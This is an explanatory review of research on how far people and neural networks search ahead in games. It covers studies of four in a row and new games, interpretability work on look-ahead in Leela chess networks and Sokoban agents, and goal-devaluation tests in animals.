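In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a series of positions and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He proposed that strong players build a tree of possible moves and go through it several times, a little deeper each time, much as chess programs do with iterative deepening. But the players' accounts showed no difference between stronger and weaker players. The two groups did differ on a memory test, in which the stronger players put more pieces in the right places when rebuilding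 a position they had memorised.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added boards with scrambled pieces as a control. Players rebuilt real positions better than scrambled ones, so a good general memory could not fully explain their performance. Chase and Simon suggested that players remember a position as a set of small familiar patterns, or *chunks*.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanation for expert strength as still "hotly contested". Some later studies found that experts and novices search alike, while others found differences. Two experiments tried to disrupt search but leave pattern recognition intact by making players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Experts' play worsened more than novices' did, which suggests that experts rely on search, although better players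 also have more room to get worse. One compromise is that novices become experts by searching deeper, and experts then become grandmasters through pattern recognition.

The dispute is hard to settle with chess because nobody has a model that reproduces, step by step, how individual people choose their moves. The decision tasks common in psychology laboratories are too simple, leaving little room for planning many moves ahead.

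### Four in a row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose a game between these extremes. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

The researchers then built a model of a human player. Its value function counts patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square empty, and multiplies each count by a weight. It adds a bonus for pieces near the centre and subtracts the opponent's total. To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

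1. Overlook some patterns at random. The model ignores them for the whole search, which represents a lapse of attention.
2. Score the position after each legal move, with some random noise, and discard moves that score too far below the best one.
3. Follow the line that currently looks best for both players to its end, score the possible next moves there, and back up the values by minimax.
4. Stop with a fixed probability, or repeat step 3. After stopping, play the move with the highest value.

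Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8 from Black's point of view. The model expands the first move and adds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the first reply, so the value of Black's move drops from 2.3 to 0.3. The other candidate is now ahead at 1.8, so the model expands it next. The tree therefore grows unevenly, as in Monte Carlo tree search, but the model updates the values of moves with minima and maxima instead of averages.

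The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the pattern weights, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability and the share of patterns it overlooks. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted these to each person by simulating the model many times and comparing its moves with the person's. For 40 people playing each other without a time limit, it correctly predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. When 30 observers watched short clips of play and judged whether the players were humans or copies of the model, they were right only 55% of the time.

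*Planning depth* is the length of the line that the fitted model considers best when it stops searching. The researchers averaged this length over ten simulated moves in each of 5,482 positions. They used the same positions for everyone, so no one's figure is higher just because they reached more complicated positions. The depth depends mainly on the stopping probability, because a model that stops later builds a larger tree.

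### What changes with practice

In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games, about as many as the laboratory players played across all five sessions. The table gives approximate changes, mostly calculated from the trend lines in the paper. *Heuristic quality* is the correlation between the value function's scores and the true minimax values.

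| | Laboratory, first to fifth session | App, first to last 20 of 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +90 | +90 |
| Planning depth | +1.0 ply | +0.9 ply |
| Share of patterns overlooked | −5 percentage points | −2 percentage points |
| Heuristic quality | −0.03 | +0.05 |

A player who gains 90 points can expect to score about 63% against their former self. For the laboratory players, deeper planning accounts for an estimated 36 of these points and better attention for 46, while slightly worse pattern weights took away about 7. These add up to about 75, so the three measures don't explain all of the improvement. The laboratory players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time doesn't explain their deeper planning.

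The app users did learn better weights, perhaps because theirs were worse to begin with. Their heuristic quality rose from 0.48 to about 0.53, the level at which the laboratory players had started. In chess, where many important patterns are far from obvious, the researchers expect experts to gain from better knowledge of patterns as well as from attention and search.

They also gave a memory test like de Groot's to 19 of the trained players and 19 people who had never played. The trained players were especially good at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses. In one position, 84% of them correctly placed a row of three, compared with 42% of the novices. The researchers suggest that experts perceive these patterns more clearly, which lets them evaluate positions faster and gives them time to search deeper. If this is right, the two sides of the chess dispute are describing parts of the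 same process.

### People and AlphaZero

The laboratory players already weighted the main patterns sensibly in their first session, and most of their improvement over about a hundred games came from using those patterns more reliably and searching further. AlphaZero started with random values and learned chess from 44 million games, though van Opheusden and colleagues consider its method a promising model of how people learn such games.

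Planning depth is harder to compare. A person and AlphaZero might both settle on a line six plies long, but AlphaZero may have examined thousands of positions before choosing it.

The model of human players differs from AlphaZero most in having no separate policy. It scores every legal move with the value function and discards the worst, so it measures planning depth and value quality but not policy quality. People may well learn to pick out the moves worth considering before they evaluate them. In the model, that skill would have to appear as something else, such as deeper search, because considering fewer moves leaves more time to follow each one. This is a serious possibility, since MuZero's performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced its policy-guided search with one that tried every move.

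### Can moves alone reveal the depth of search?

The stone game shows why it is hard to infer search depth from a player's moves. Like the program in the earlier example, Anna knows the exact values of piles of up to four stones, treats larger piles as worth 0 and searches three plies. Ben searches only one ply, but he knows the exact values of piles of up to eight stones. He also treats larger piles as worth 0. From ten stones, both remove two. Anna finds the win by searching, while Ben already knows that eight is a losing pile. Their scores agree for every move from every pile, so if they break ties at random, an observer can't tell them apart by their moves, however many games they play.

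The same is true in any game. Suppose one player searches *d* plies with the evaluation function e. A second player searches one ply with a different function:

e′(s) = V(s, d − 1)

These are the values that the first player's search would return if it were one ply shallower. The two players therefore give every move the same score, so moves alone can't rule out a player with a very good value function and hardly any search.

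Van Opheusden and colleagues get around this by assuming that people's value functions are simple weighted counts of a few patterns. Such a count can't predict how most long forced sequences end, so when people find these sequences, a model that searches fits best. In one position, a version of the model without tree search rates a losing move highest, while the full model finds a draw that depends on a forced sequence of ten moves.

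The inference depends on that assumption. People may use patterns that the model lacks, and if they learned to weigh those patterns better, the improvement might look like deeper planning in the model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they checked 22 alternative versions of the model, including one with an extra three-piece pattern, and stronger players planned deeper in every version where the comparison applied.

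The evidence that players search deeper with practice is stronger than the evidence for exactly how deep they search. The fitted depths are mostly between four and six plies, which is more than players say they look ahead and more than earlier studies found. The model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice is settled. When the researchers made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. They couldn't tell from moves alone exactly when people stop searching, but the estimated depth still increased with expertise across a range of stopping rules.

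### Clocks, eyes and new positions

Anna and Ben make the same moves, but Anna does more calculation to choose them. We would therefore expect her to take longer over positions that need more calculation, to look at squares where later moves might go, and to play worse than Ben when time is short. Van Opheusden and colleagues looked for each of these signs in human players.

- They predicted how long each move would take from the size of the model's search tree. The average correlation with people's actual times was 0.35.
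- They tracked the eyes of ten players. The squares that the model considered during its search resembled those the players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. The match was closest for the next move, but moves up to seven plies ahead also helped to predict where people looked.
- They gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth was about 0.6 plies greater with 20 seconds than with 5.

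The eye movements are the hardest of these results to explain without search, because the model had been fitted only to moves. But the correlations are moderate, and people may also look at a square just to check a pattern. The time-pressure result is odd because extra time did not make people play better. According to the model, players with 20 seconds overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. This explanation comes from the same model that the experiment was meant to test, so it needs independent support.

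The researchers also used people's games to predict their responses in two new tasks. When people chose between two moves in positions selected to be difficult, the model predicted 59% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. When people rated their winning chances, their ratings correlated with the model's values at 0.38. Someone who had only memorised good moves wouldn't know what to do in an unfamiliar position, so tests like these help to rule out memorisation, though not a value function that works well in new positions.

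The time players spend on their moves provides similar evidence. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million Lichess games that used Stockfish to estimate how much a player would gain from searching deeply rather than shallowly. Players spent more time on positions where the gain was larger, and the effect was greater for stronger players. This suggests people choose when to think hard, but the study didn't measure how many plies they searched.

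### Playing a game for the first time

People who are new to a game have had no chance to learn a good value function for it. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such people using 121 variants of games like noughts and crosses. Some variants had larger boards, some gave one player an extra move, and in the *misère* variants, a player who completed a line lost.

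The researchers asked 238 people to read the rules of each game and, without playing it, estimate how likely it was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. They compared these estimates with those of several models. One model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one ply ahead and scores each move by how much it advances the player's own lines and blocks the opponent's. It usually picks a high-scoring move but sometimes picks a lower-scoring one. To judge a whole game, it simulates about six games against itself and uses the results.

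| Model | Look-ahead for each move | Variation in people's estimates explained |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | one ply | 81% |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | one ply | 53% |
| Expert Gamer, based on the four-in-a-row model | about five plies | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | many simulated continuations | 60% |
| Random moves | none | 47% |

No model could be expected to do much better than 81%, because the estimates of one half of the participants explained only 82% of the variation in the other half's estimates.

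Another 302 people played some of the games, each once. On average, the Intuitive Gamer gave the moves they made about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer did. Its advantage shrank late in the game, when versions that searched deeper did about as well, perhaps because fewer legal moves make it easier to think ahead. The Intuitive Gamer also did relatively badly on misère games.

These results seem to conflict with the planning depth of about five plies in the first session of four in a row. But the laboratory players had half an hour to get used to a single game, and the random stopping rule probably inflated their estimated depth. The Expert Gamer also has a more sophisticated value function, so its worse fit can't be attributed to search depth alone. However, Collins and colleagues found that deeper search alone made the Intuitive Gamer's predictions of people's estimates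 worse.

### Where minimax fails as a description of people

Unlike a program with alpha-beta pruning, people skip moves that could affect the result. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to accept large losses to reach larger gains later. They considered several routes but tended to abandon those that looked bad early on, much as Shannon's selective program might drop a winning sacrifice. People also overlook immediate wins or fail to block them, and the four-in-a-row model needs lapses of attention mainly to explain these mistakes.

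People also search slowly. In some brain recordings, people took about 0.8 seconds to imagine each step of a plan. At that rate, a player could go through only about 25 positions in 20 seconds. Other recordings show sequences that run several times faster, and researchers don't yet know whether the slow and fast sequences serve different functions.

People usually stop searching long before the end of the game. One proposal is that they search a few steps ahead and then rely on values learned by habit, which resembles a depth-limited search with a learned evaluation function. People seem to stop more sensibly than a program with a fixed depth limit, because they tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their choice.

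Even the value of an outcome may depend on more than the rules. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, players turned down 59 of their opponents' 142 draw offers. They were somewhat more willing to play on from a poor position if the game seemed fun.

It is less clear how far people allow for their opponent's mistakes. The four-in-a-row model assumes that they don't, since it uses minimax, in which the opponent always chooses the reply that the player thinks is best. The best evidence that people do allow for mistakes comes from their estimates for unfamiliar games. The Intuitive Gamer model simulates two imperfect players, and it explained far less of people's answers when the randomness in their play was removed. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's answers.

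But expecting beginners to make mistakes is different from setting a trap for them. The Intuitive Gamer doesn't simulate the opponent's reply when it chooses a move, so we can learn little from its success about whether people choose moves that make an opponent's mistake more likely. Kuperwajs and colleagues consider it an open question how people work out what others know and use it when thinking many steps ahead.

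## Look-ahead inside trained networks

Moves alone don't show how far a player searched, but researchers can read every number a neural network computes to choose a move, change some of them, and check whether the move changes. Several groups have done this to find out whether a network that plays without an outside search program has learned to look ahead within its own computation.

### Four requirements

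Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a position where White's only winning move is a knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If a network plays the knight move, we could make four claims about how it did so, each of which needs its own evidence:

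1. *Representation*: some of the numbers inside the network encode the later rook move to h4.
2. *Causal use*: changing those numbers makes the network less likely to play the knight move.
3. *Comparison*: the network also represents other lines, and its choice depends on which line is better.
4. *Minimax back-up*: the network values each line by taking the maximum over White's moves and the minimum over Black's.

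A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses that information to choose its present move. If it also compares alternatives, it searches. It does internally what a minimax program does only if it also backs up values by the minimax rule.

### Future moves on their squares

Jenner and colleagues studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero that plays strongly without search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. For each of the 64 squares, it keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer updates. It scores each move using the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

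They wanted positions that are hard to play well by rules of thumb, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met three conditions:

- Leela's network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%;
- a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of those moves at most 10%;
- the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

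About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

The main experiment used *activation patching*. For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered copy of the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that spoiled the winning move but hardly changed the small network's move probabilities, so that a rule of thumb would probably miss the difference. They then ran Leela's network on the original position but replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. If the winning move lost much of its probability, the network's choice depended on information held at that square.

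They measured the loss in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. (Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the solver's second, like the rook move to h4.) The researchers also patched every other square except the altered one and the landing square of the first move. Patching the most important of these in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

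The researchers also found a route by which this information could reach the first move. A transformer passes information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers set the weight between these two squares to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move dropped by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

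The researchers identified 78 other heads that follow the movements of particular pieces (knights, bishops and rooks). When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. In the example, this would keep the network from using the fact that a rook on h4 attacks the king. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

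Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from the activations. Given the first move, it predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe couldn't have worked out most of the answers by itself. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the patching results show that the network uses it.

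### How far the puzzles limit the result

These results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but the researchers picked positions where look-ahead was most likely. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and the experiments provide little evidence about quiet ones. The researchers also used only puzzles that the network solves, because they couldn't know which line it might follow in the others.

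A more specific concern is that the results may depend on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were similar but weaker in the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles. The head in layer 12 was an exception. In those puzzles, removing its other weights did more damage than removing the one that links the third move to the first, so its role may be specific to sacrifices.

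*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) supports this reading. Cruz sorted puzzles for the same network by which moves landed on the same square. The head mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a large effect. The network therefore seems to have several mechanisms for different types of position, and researchers understand the one for sacrifices best.

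### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz's probes could also predict the fifth and seventh moves, but less accurately the further ahead the move was. Accuracy for the seventh, the solver's fourth move, was low but still better than with a random network. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. This fairly describes the probe results, but they don't show that the network reliably calculates seven plies. The effect of patching the fifth move's square ranged from strong in some types of puzzle to barely visible in others.

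To test whether the network compares alternative moves, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which the network gave a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in the line starting with B often made the network more likely to play A. This suggests that the network represents the continuations of both moves and that both affect its choice.

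However, the network may score the two moves separately and compare them only at the end. It converts its scores to probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. If A and B start with equal scores and patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises from 50% to

1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73%

although nothing in the calculation for A has changed. A one-ply search also scores moves separately and then picks the highest, so this still counts as comparison. But it doesn't show that the network compares alternatives later in a line, such as two possible replies by the opponent.

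*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found that the calculations for different moves are mostly separate. The researchers broke down a newer Leela network into *features*, each of which responds to a pattern such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They then picked the 100 features that most affected each of the network's top two moves in a position. The overlap averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features, and was below 2% when the network rated one move clearly higher. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67%, but those for the other move by only 2%.

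Parallel calculations for several moves are not necessarily look-ahead, because many of the features describe only the current position. In one reported example, the calculation includes later moves, but the overlap figures don't show how common this is.

### Patterns that resemble look-ahead

A network might have learned the whole knight sacrifice as a single pattern, in which a knight can be sacrificed near the king, a pawn must capture it, and a rook can then reach an open column. The pattern would include h4 as an important square, so patching h4 would hurt the network's play and a probe could read the square from the activations. The network could therefore represent h4 and use that representation to choose its move without calculating step by step.

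Cruz acknowledges he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But a large collection of unrelated patterns wouldn't easily explain all the results. The head in layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or later in the line. The heads for knights, bishops and rooks seem to apply those pieces' movement rules to positions that haven't arisen yet. The network has probably learned some reusable parts of a look-ahead calculation, even if it combines them with patterns it has learned whole.

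By the definition used here, a network that recognises a whole combination from a pattern is still looking ahead if information about the later moves affects its choice. Pattern recognition is a more serious objection to the claim that the network searches, because a network can recognise a single pattern without comparing lines of play.

### Winning moves that the network passes over

A minimax search that reaches a checkmate always ranks it above an unfinished line, but Leela's networks sometimes do not. In one position from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7.

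The network does have information relevant to the checkmate. Some of its features represent that a white bishop protects h7, and another marks squares that Black's rook defends. Changing this second feature to mark h7 as defended lowered the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%. But removing White's own pawn from g2, which seems unrelated to the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. The researchers think the pawn led the network to overrate a defensive consideration.

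A one-ply search that recognises checkmate would never make this mistake.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and worked out which move it would play if it skipped its later layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played a different one. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". About 46% of them end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead of the solution.

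An intermediate layer could find such moves by luck. Stopping after layer 10 gives a player rated only 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network, and most of the solutions start with a check or a capture, so a crude preference for forcing moves could also produce them. But 63% of the puzzles were still solved after the network's last attention step, so the network often lost the correct move only at the very end. The researchers also repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found much the same signs of look-ahead as in solved puzzles, though patching and removing attention weights had somewhat smaller effects.

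They then found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play. When they changed the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is strong evidence that a preference for safety can override a winning line, but weaker evidence that the network would play better without the preference, because most of these puzzles call for a sacrifice, unlike most positions.

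Leela's network also has a value output. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network played, so a program that tried both moves and compared their values would have chosen the winning one. Miłosz and colleagues also found that when the newer network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its policy's second choice 71% of the time.

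A preference for safety may still be sensible. If the network's evaluations of long combinations are often wrong, it should sometimes discount a sacrifice that seems to win. But doing so means weighing an uncertain line against general experience, whereas minimax backs up the value of the line alone.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Comparison is easier to study in the puzzle Sokoban because there is no opponent. The player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a model of the game to query. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps a memory between actions.

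The researchers say a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then tried to replace the network's plan. In specially built levels, the last box could reach its target by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the box towards the long one. With changes to the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% after random changes of similar size. In a similar test with routes for the player instead of a box, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The researchers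 had to mark the short route as unused at every step, but they only had to give the direction at the start of the long route, and the network worked out the rest.

The plans also improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting. During training, the network started to benefit from waiting at about the same time as it developed clear plans. The evidence that it evaluates plans is less systematic and comes from examples in which the network first plans a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the direct route is blocked.

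Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same type. Its memory contains 96 maps of the board, and 59 of them store planned paths. In one of these maps, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right. When the researchers erased what these 59 maps carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5%.

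The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. It puts negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another path develop.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

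In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first, but then only one remained. Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active. This is much more direct evidence of comparison than the Leela studies provide, because it identifies the alternatives and the connections used to choose between them.

The way positive and negative numbers spread along a path resembles value backup, but the numbers don't measure how good the path is. The network loses 0.1 points for each step in training, yet longer paths don't get lower numbers. The network favours short routes because it extends all paths at about the same speed, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

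Memorising positions would not explain these results well. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. All these networks store information in a grid that matches the board, which may make such plans easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a second game, but they consider it an open question whether networks in general learn to plan.

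### Language models that write out variations

A language model can also write out several lines of play before it outputs a move. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as working memory and carry out many more steps of calculation than it has layers. If it writes down two lines and chooses the better one, the search takes place in the text instead of inside a single run of the network.

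Bush and colleagues compare the changing plans of their Sokoban network to the self-corrections that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, makes in its written reasoning. They note that most research on reasoning in networks has studied only behaviour. When a model writes out variations, readers can easily check which future moves it represents, but the text doesn't show whether those moves influence its choice. The model could settle on a move first and then write variations that support it. To test this, researchers could replace a strong reply in the text with a harmless one and check whether the model's final move changes.

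### Which requirements each study meets

| Study | Representation | Causal use | Comparison | Minimax back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | yes | yes | not tested | not tested |
| Cruz, Leela | yes, weak at the seventh move | yes | partly, between first moves | not tested |
| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* | in an example | in an example | partly, between first moves | not tested; one missed checkmate counts against it |
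| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | yes | yes, but other preferences can override it | not tested | not tested; forgotten checkmates count against it |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | yes | yes | in examples | does not apply, as there is no opponent |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | yes | yes | yes | does not apply, as there is no opponent |

Jenner and colleagues did not find that the squares of the opponent's moves mattered as much as those of the solver's, and Cruz found no type of puzzle in which the square of a separate second or fourth move had a significant direct role. We might expect the opponent's squares to matter equally under minimax, which depends on the opponent's best reply, but these results don't rule it out. The opponent's replies were mostly obvious, and a winning move still wins if the best reply to it is removed.

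A better test would use positions where the opponent has two serious replies. Suppose they are worth +0.6 and −0.2 to the solver. Researchers could alter the position to make one reply better for the solver, then check how the network's value for the first move changes. The table shows how that value would change under three ways of combining the replies.

| Values of the two replies | Minimax | Average of both replies | Only the line that was originally best for the opponent |
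|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| +1.0 and −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| +0.6 and +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.8 |

The last row matters most, because minimax switches to the other reply when the original one is no longer the opponent's best. A network that follows only one line of play would miss the switch, even if it represented that line perfectly and used it to choose its move.

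## What happens when the goal or the rules change

We can tell planning from stored responses by reading a network's activations, but we can also test for it using only the player's moves. We change what counts as winning, or which moves are legal, and check whether the player's next move suits the new game. A planner can use the new goal or rule in its calculation immediately. A player that looks up stored moves keeps making the old ones until it learns new ones, so the test has to come before any practice at the new game.

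### A new goal and a new rule

If the stone game changes so that taking the last stone loses, a minimax program needs only a new value for an empty pile. The losing piles become 1, 5, 9 and so on, so from six stones the program takes one and leaves five.

A player following a policy stored for the original game divides the number of stones by four and takes the remainder. From six stones, the player takes two and leaves four. The opponent then takes three, so the player has to take the last stone, which loses under the changed rules.

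If the original goal is restored but players may take at most two stones, the losing piles become the multiples of three. From five stones, minimax takes two and leaves three, while the stored policy takes one and leaves four. The opponent can then win by taking one and leaving three. From seven stones, the stored move is to take three, which is no longer legal.

The test works only in positions where the old and new best moves differ. From 13 or 14 stones, for example, the stored policy still makes the right move under the two-stone limit, so a correct move there is not evidence of planning.

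Minimax adapts to a change in the rules or the goal because its model of the game and its outcome values are separate components. A stored policy or value function depends on both, so a change to either can make it wrong.

### Planning with old values

Most game programs fall between these two extremes because they search to a limited depth and then use a learned evaluation function. Suppose a program has learned the exact values of the original stone game. Its programmer then changes the value of an empty pile so that taking the last stone loses, but does not update the learned values. The table shows how the program scores its moves from six stones.

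| Search depth | Removing 1 | Removing 2 | Removing 3 | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | −1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 plies | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 plies | −1 | −1 | −1 | any |
| 4 plies | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 (correct) |

The one-ply search never reaches an empty pile, so it plays exactly like the stored policy. A deeper search reaches more finished games, and their new values replace more of the old ones. At four plies, the program finds the winning move.

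From 22 stones, every game lasts at least eight plies. A search of seven plies or fewer therefore returns the old values, and the program takes two stones, although taking one is now the winning move. The program plans in both cases, but it adapts to the new goal only as far as its search reaches finished games.

Changing the rule has a similar effect. If the programmer limits players to two stones per turn but keeps the old learned values, the program needs a three-ply search to find the right move from five stones.

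This test can also distinguish Anna from Ben, the two players whose moves were identical in the original game. Anna searches three plies, while Ben searches one and knows the values of more piles. Suppose both are told that whoever takes the last stone now loses, and each has to move from a pile of four. Anna finds that she has to take three. Ben's search stops at piles that he remembers as wins for the opponent, so he rates all three moves as lost and has to guess.

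In chess, a search from the middle of the game reaches few finished games, so a program with a learned evaluation function would mostly continue to play for the old goal. AlphaZero's learned policy would also direct its search towards moves that used to be good. A new rule would be a problem for MuZero too, because its model of the game is learned, and a programmer can't simply edit it. All these programs could learn the new game by more self-play, but the test would then no longer measure how well they play it without practice.

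Tests of chess networks on variants such as Horde also changed the goal, but the networks' input could not encode the new goal.

### The same test for animals

Psychologists have long used this kind of test to find out what animals learn from rewards. Edward Thorndike thought a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. If so, a rat that has earned food by pressing a lever will press again when it encounters the lever, whether or not it still wants the food. Edward Tolman thought rats learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) credit Robert Rescorla, Ruth Colwill, Tony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine with pointing out that the two theories make contradictory predictions about what happens when the outcome changes.

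Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for goal-directed behaviour, both now standard in the field:

1. The behaviour reflects knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences.
2. The outcome is desirable to the animal at the moment of choice.

*Outcome devaluation* tests the second criterion. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. They then give the rat the lever back but withhold the food, so it can't learn from new experience that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. If it presses less than a rat whose food kept its value, its behaviour is goal-directed by this criterion.

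*Contingency degradation* tests the first criterion, for example by making the food equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less. In the stone game, devaluation therefore corresponds to a new goal, and contingency degradation to a new rule.

Researchers can also make an outcome more valuable. In one experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. Later, when the rats lacked salt, those that had earned the salt solution pressed more than those that had earned water, although the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned that the lever produced salt before they had any particular need for it.

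### Short and long training

Animals often pass these tests after a little training and fail them after a lot. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some spent two days on the final training schedule and others spent seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it got the other flavour instead, to control for the effect of being full.

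The mice trained briefly pressed the lever much less when they had just drunk the flavour it used to deliver. The mice trained for longer pressed it about as much in both tests.

The researchers then reversed the rule. A drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the clock. The mice with long training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. This result is harder to interpret than the devaluation result because the mice had to discover the new rule during the test, so their behaviour also depended on how quickly they learned.

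Manusky and colleagues also reversed the effect of long training by inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region associated with habits. Mice with long training then responded to both changes again, so the training had apparently not erased what they knew about the lever and the drink.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this pattern with two systems that work in parallel. A *model-based* system finds the value of an action by tree search, while a *model-free* system retrieves a stored, or *cached*, value that it learned by a temporal-difference method.

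Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get food worth 1. Both systems learn that pressing the lever is worth 1. If illness then reduces the value of the food to 0, tree search follows the two steps to the food and returns 0 at once. The cached value is a single number with no record of which food it came from, so it stays at 1 until the rat learns otherwise by experience.

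In the theory, each system estimates how uncertain its values are, and the more certain system controls the action. Tree search has the advantage early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. Cached values take longer to learn, but they can overtake tree search later because every step of a search adds some error, while retrieving a cached value adds almost none.

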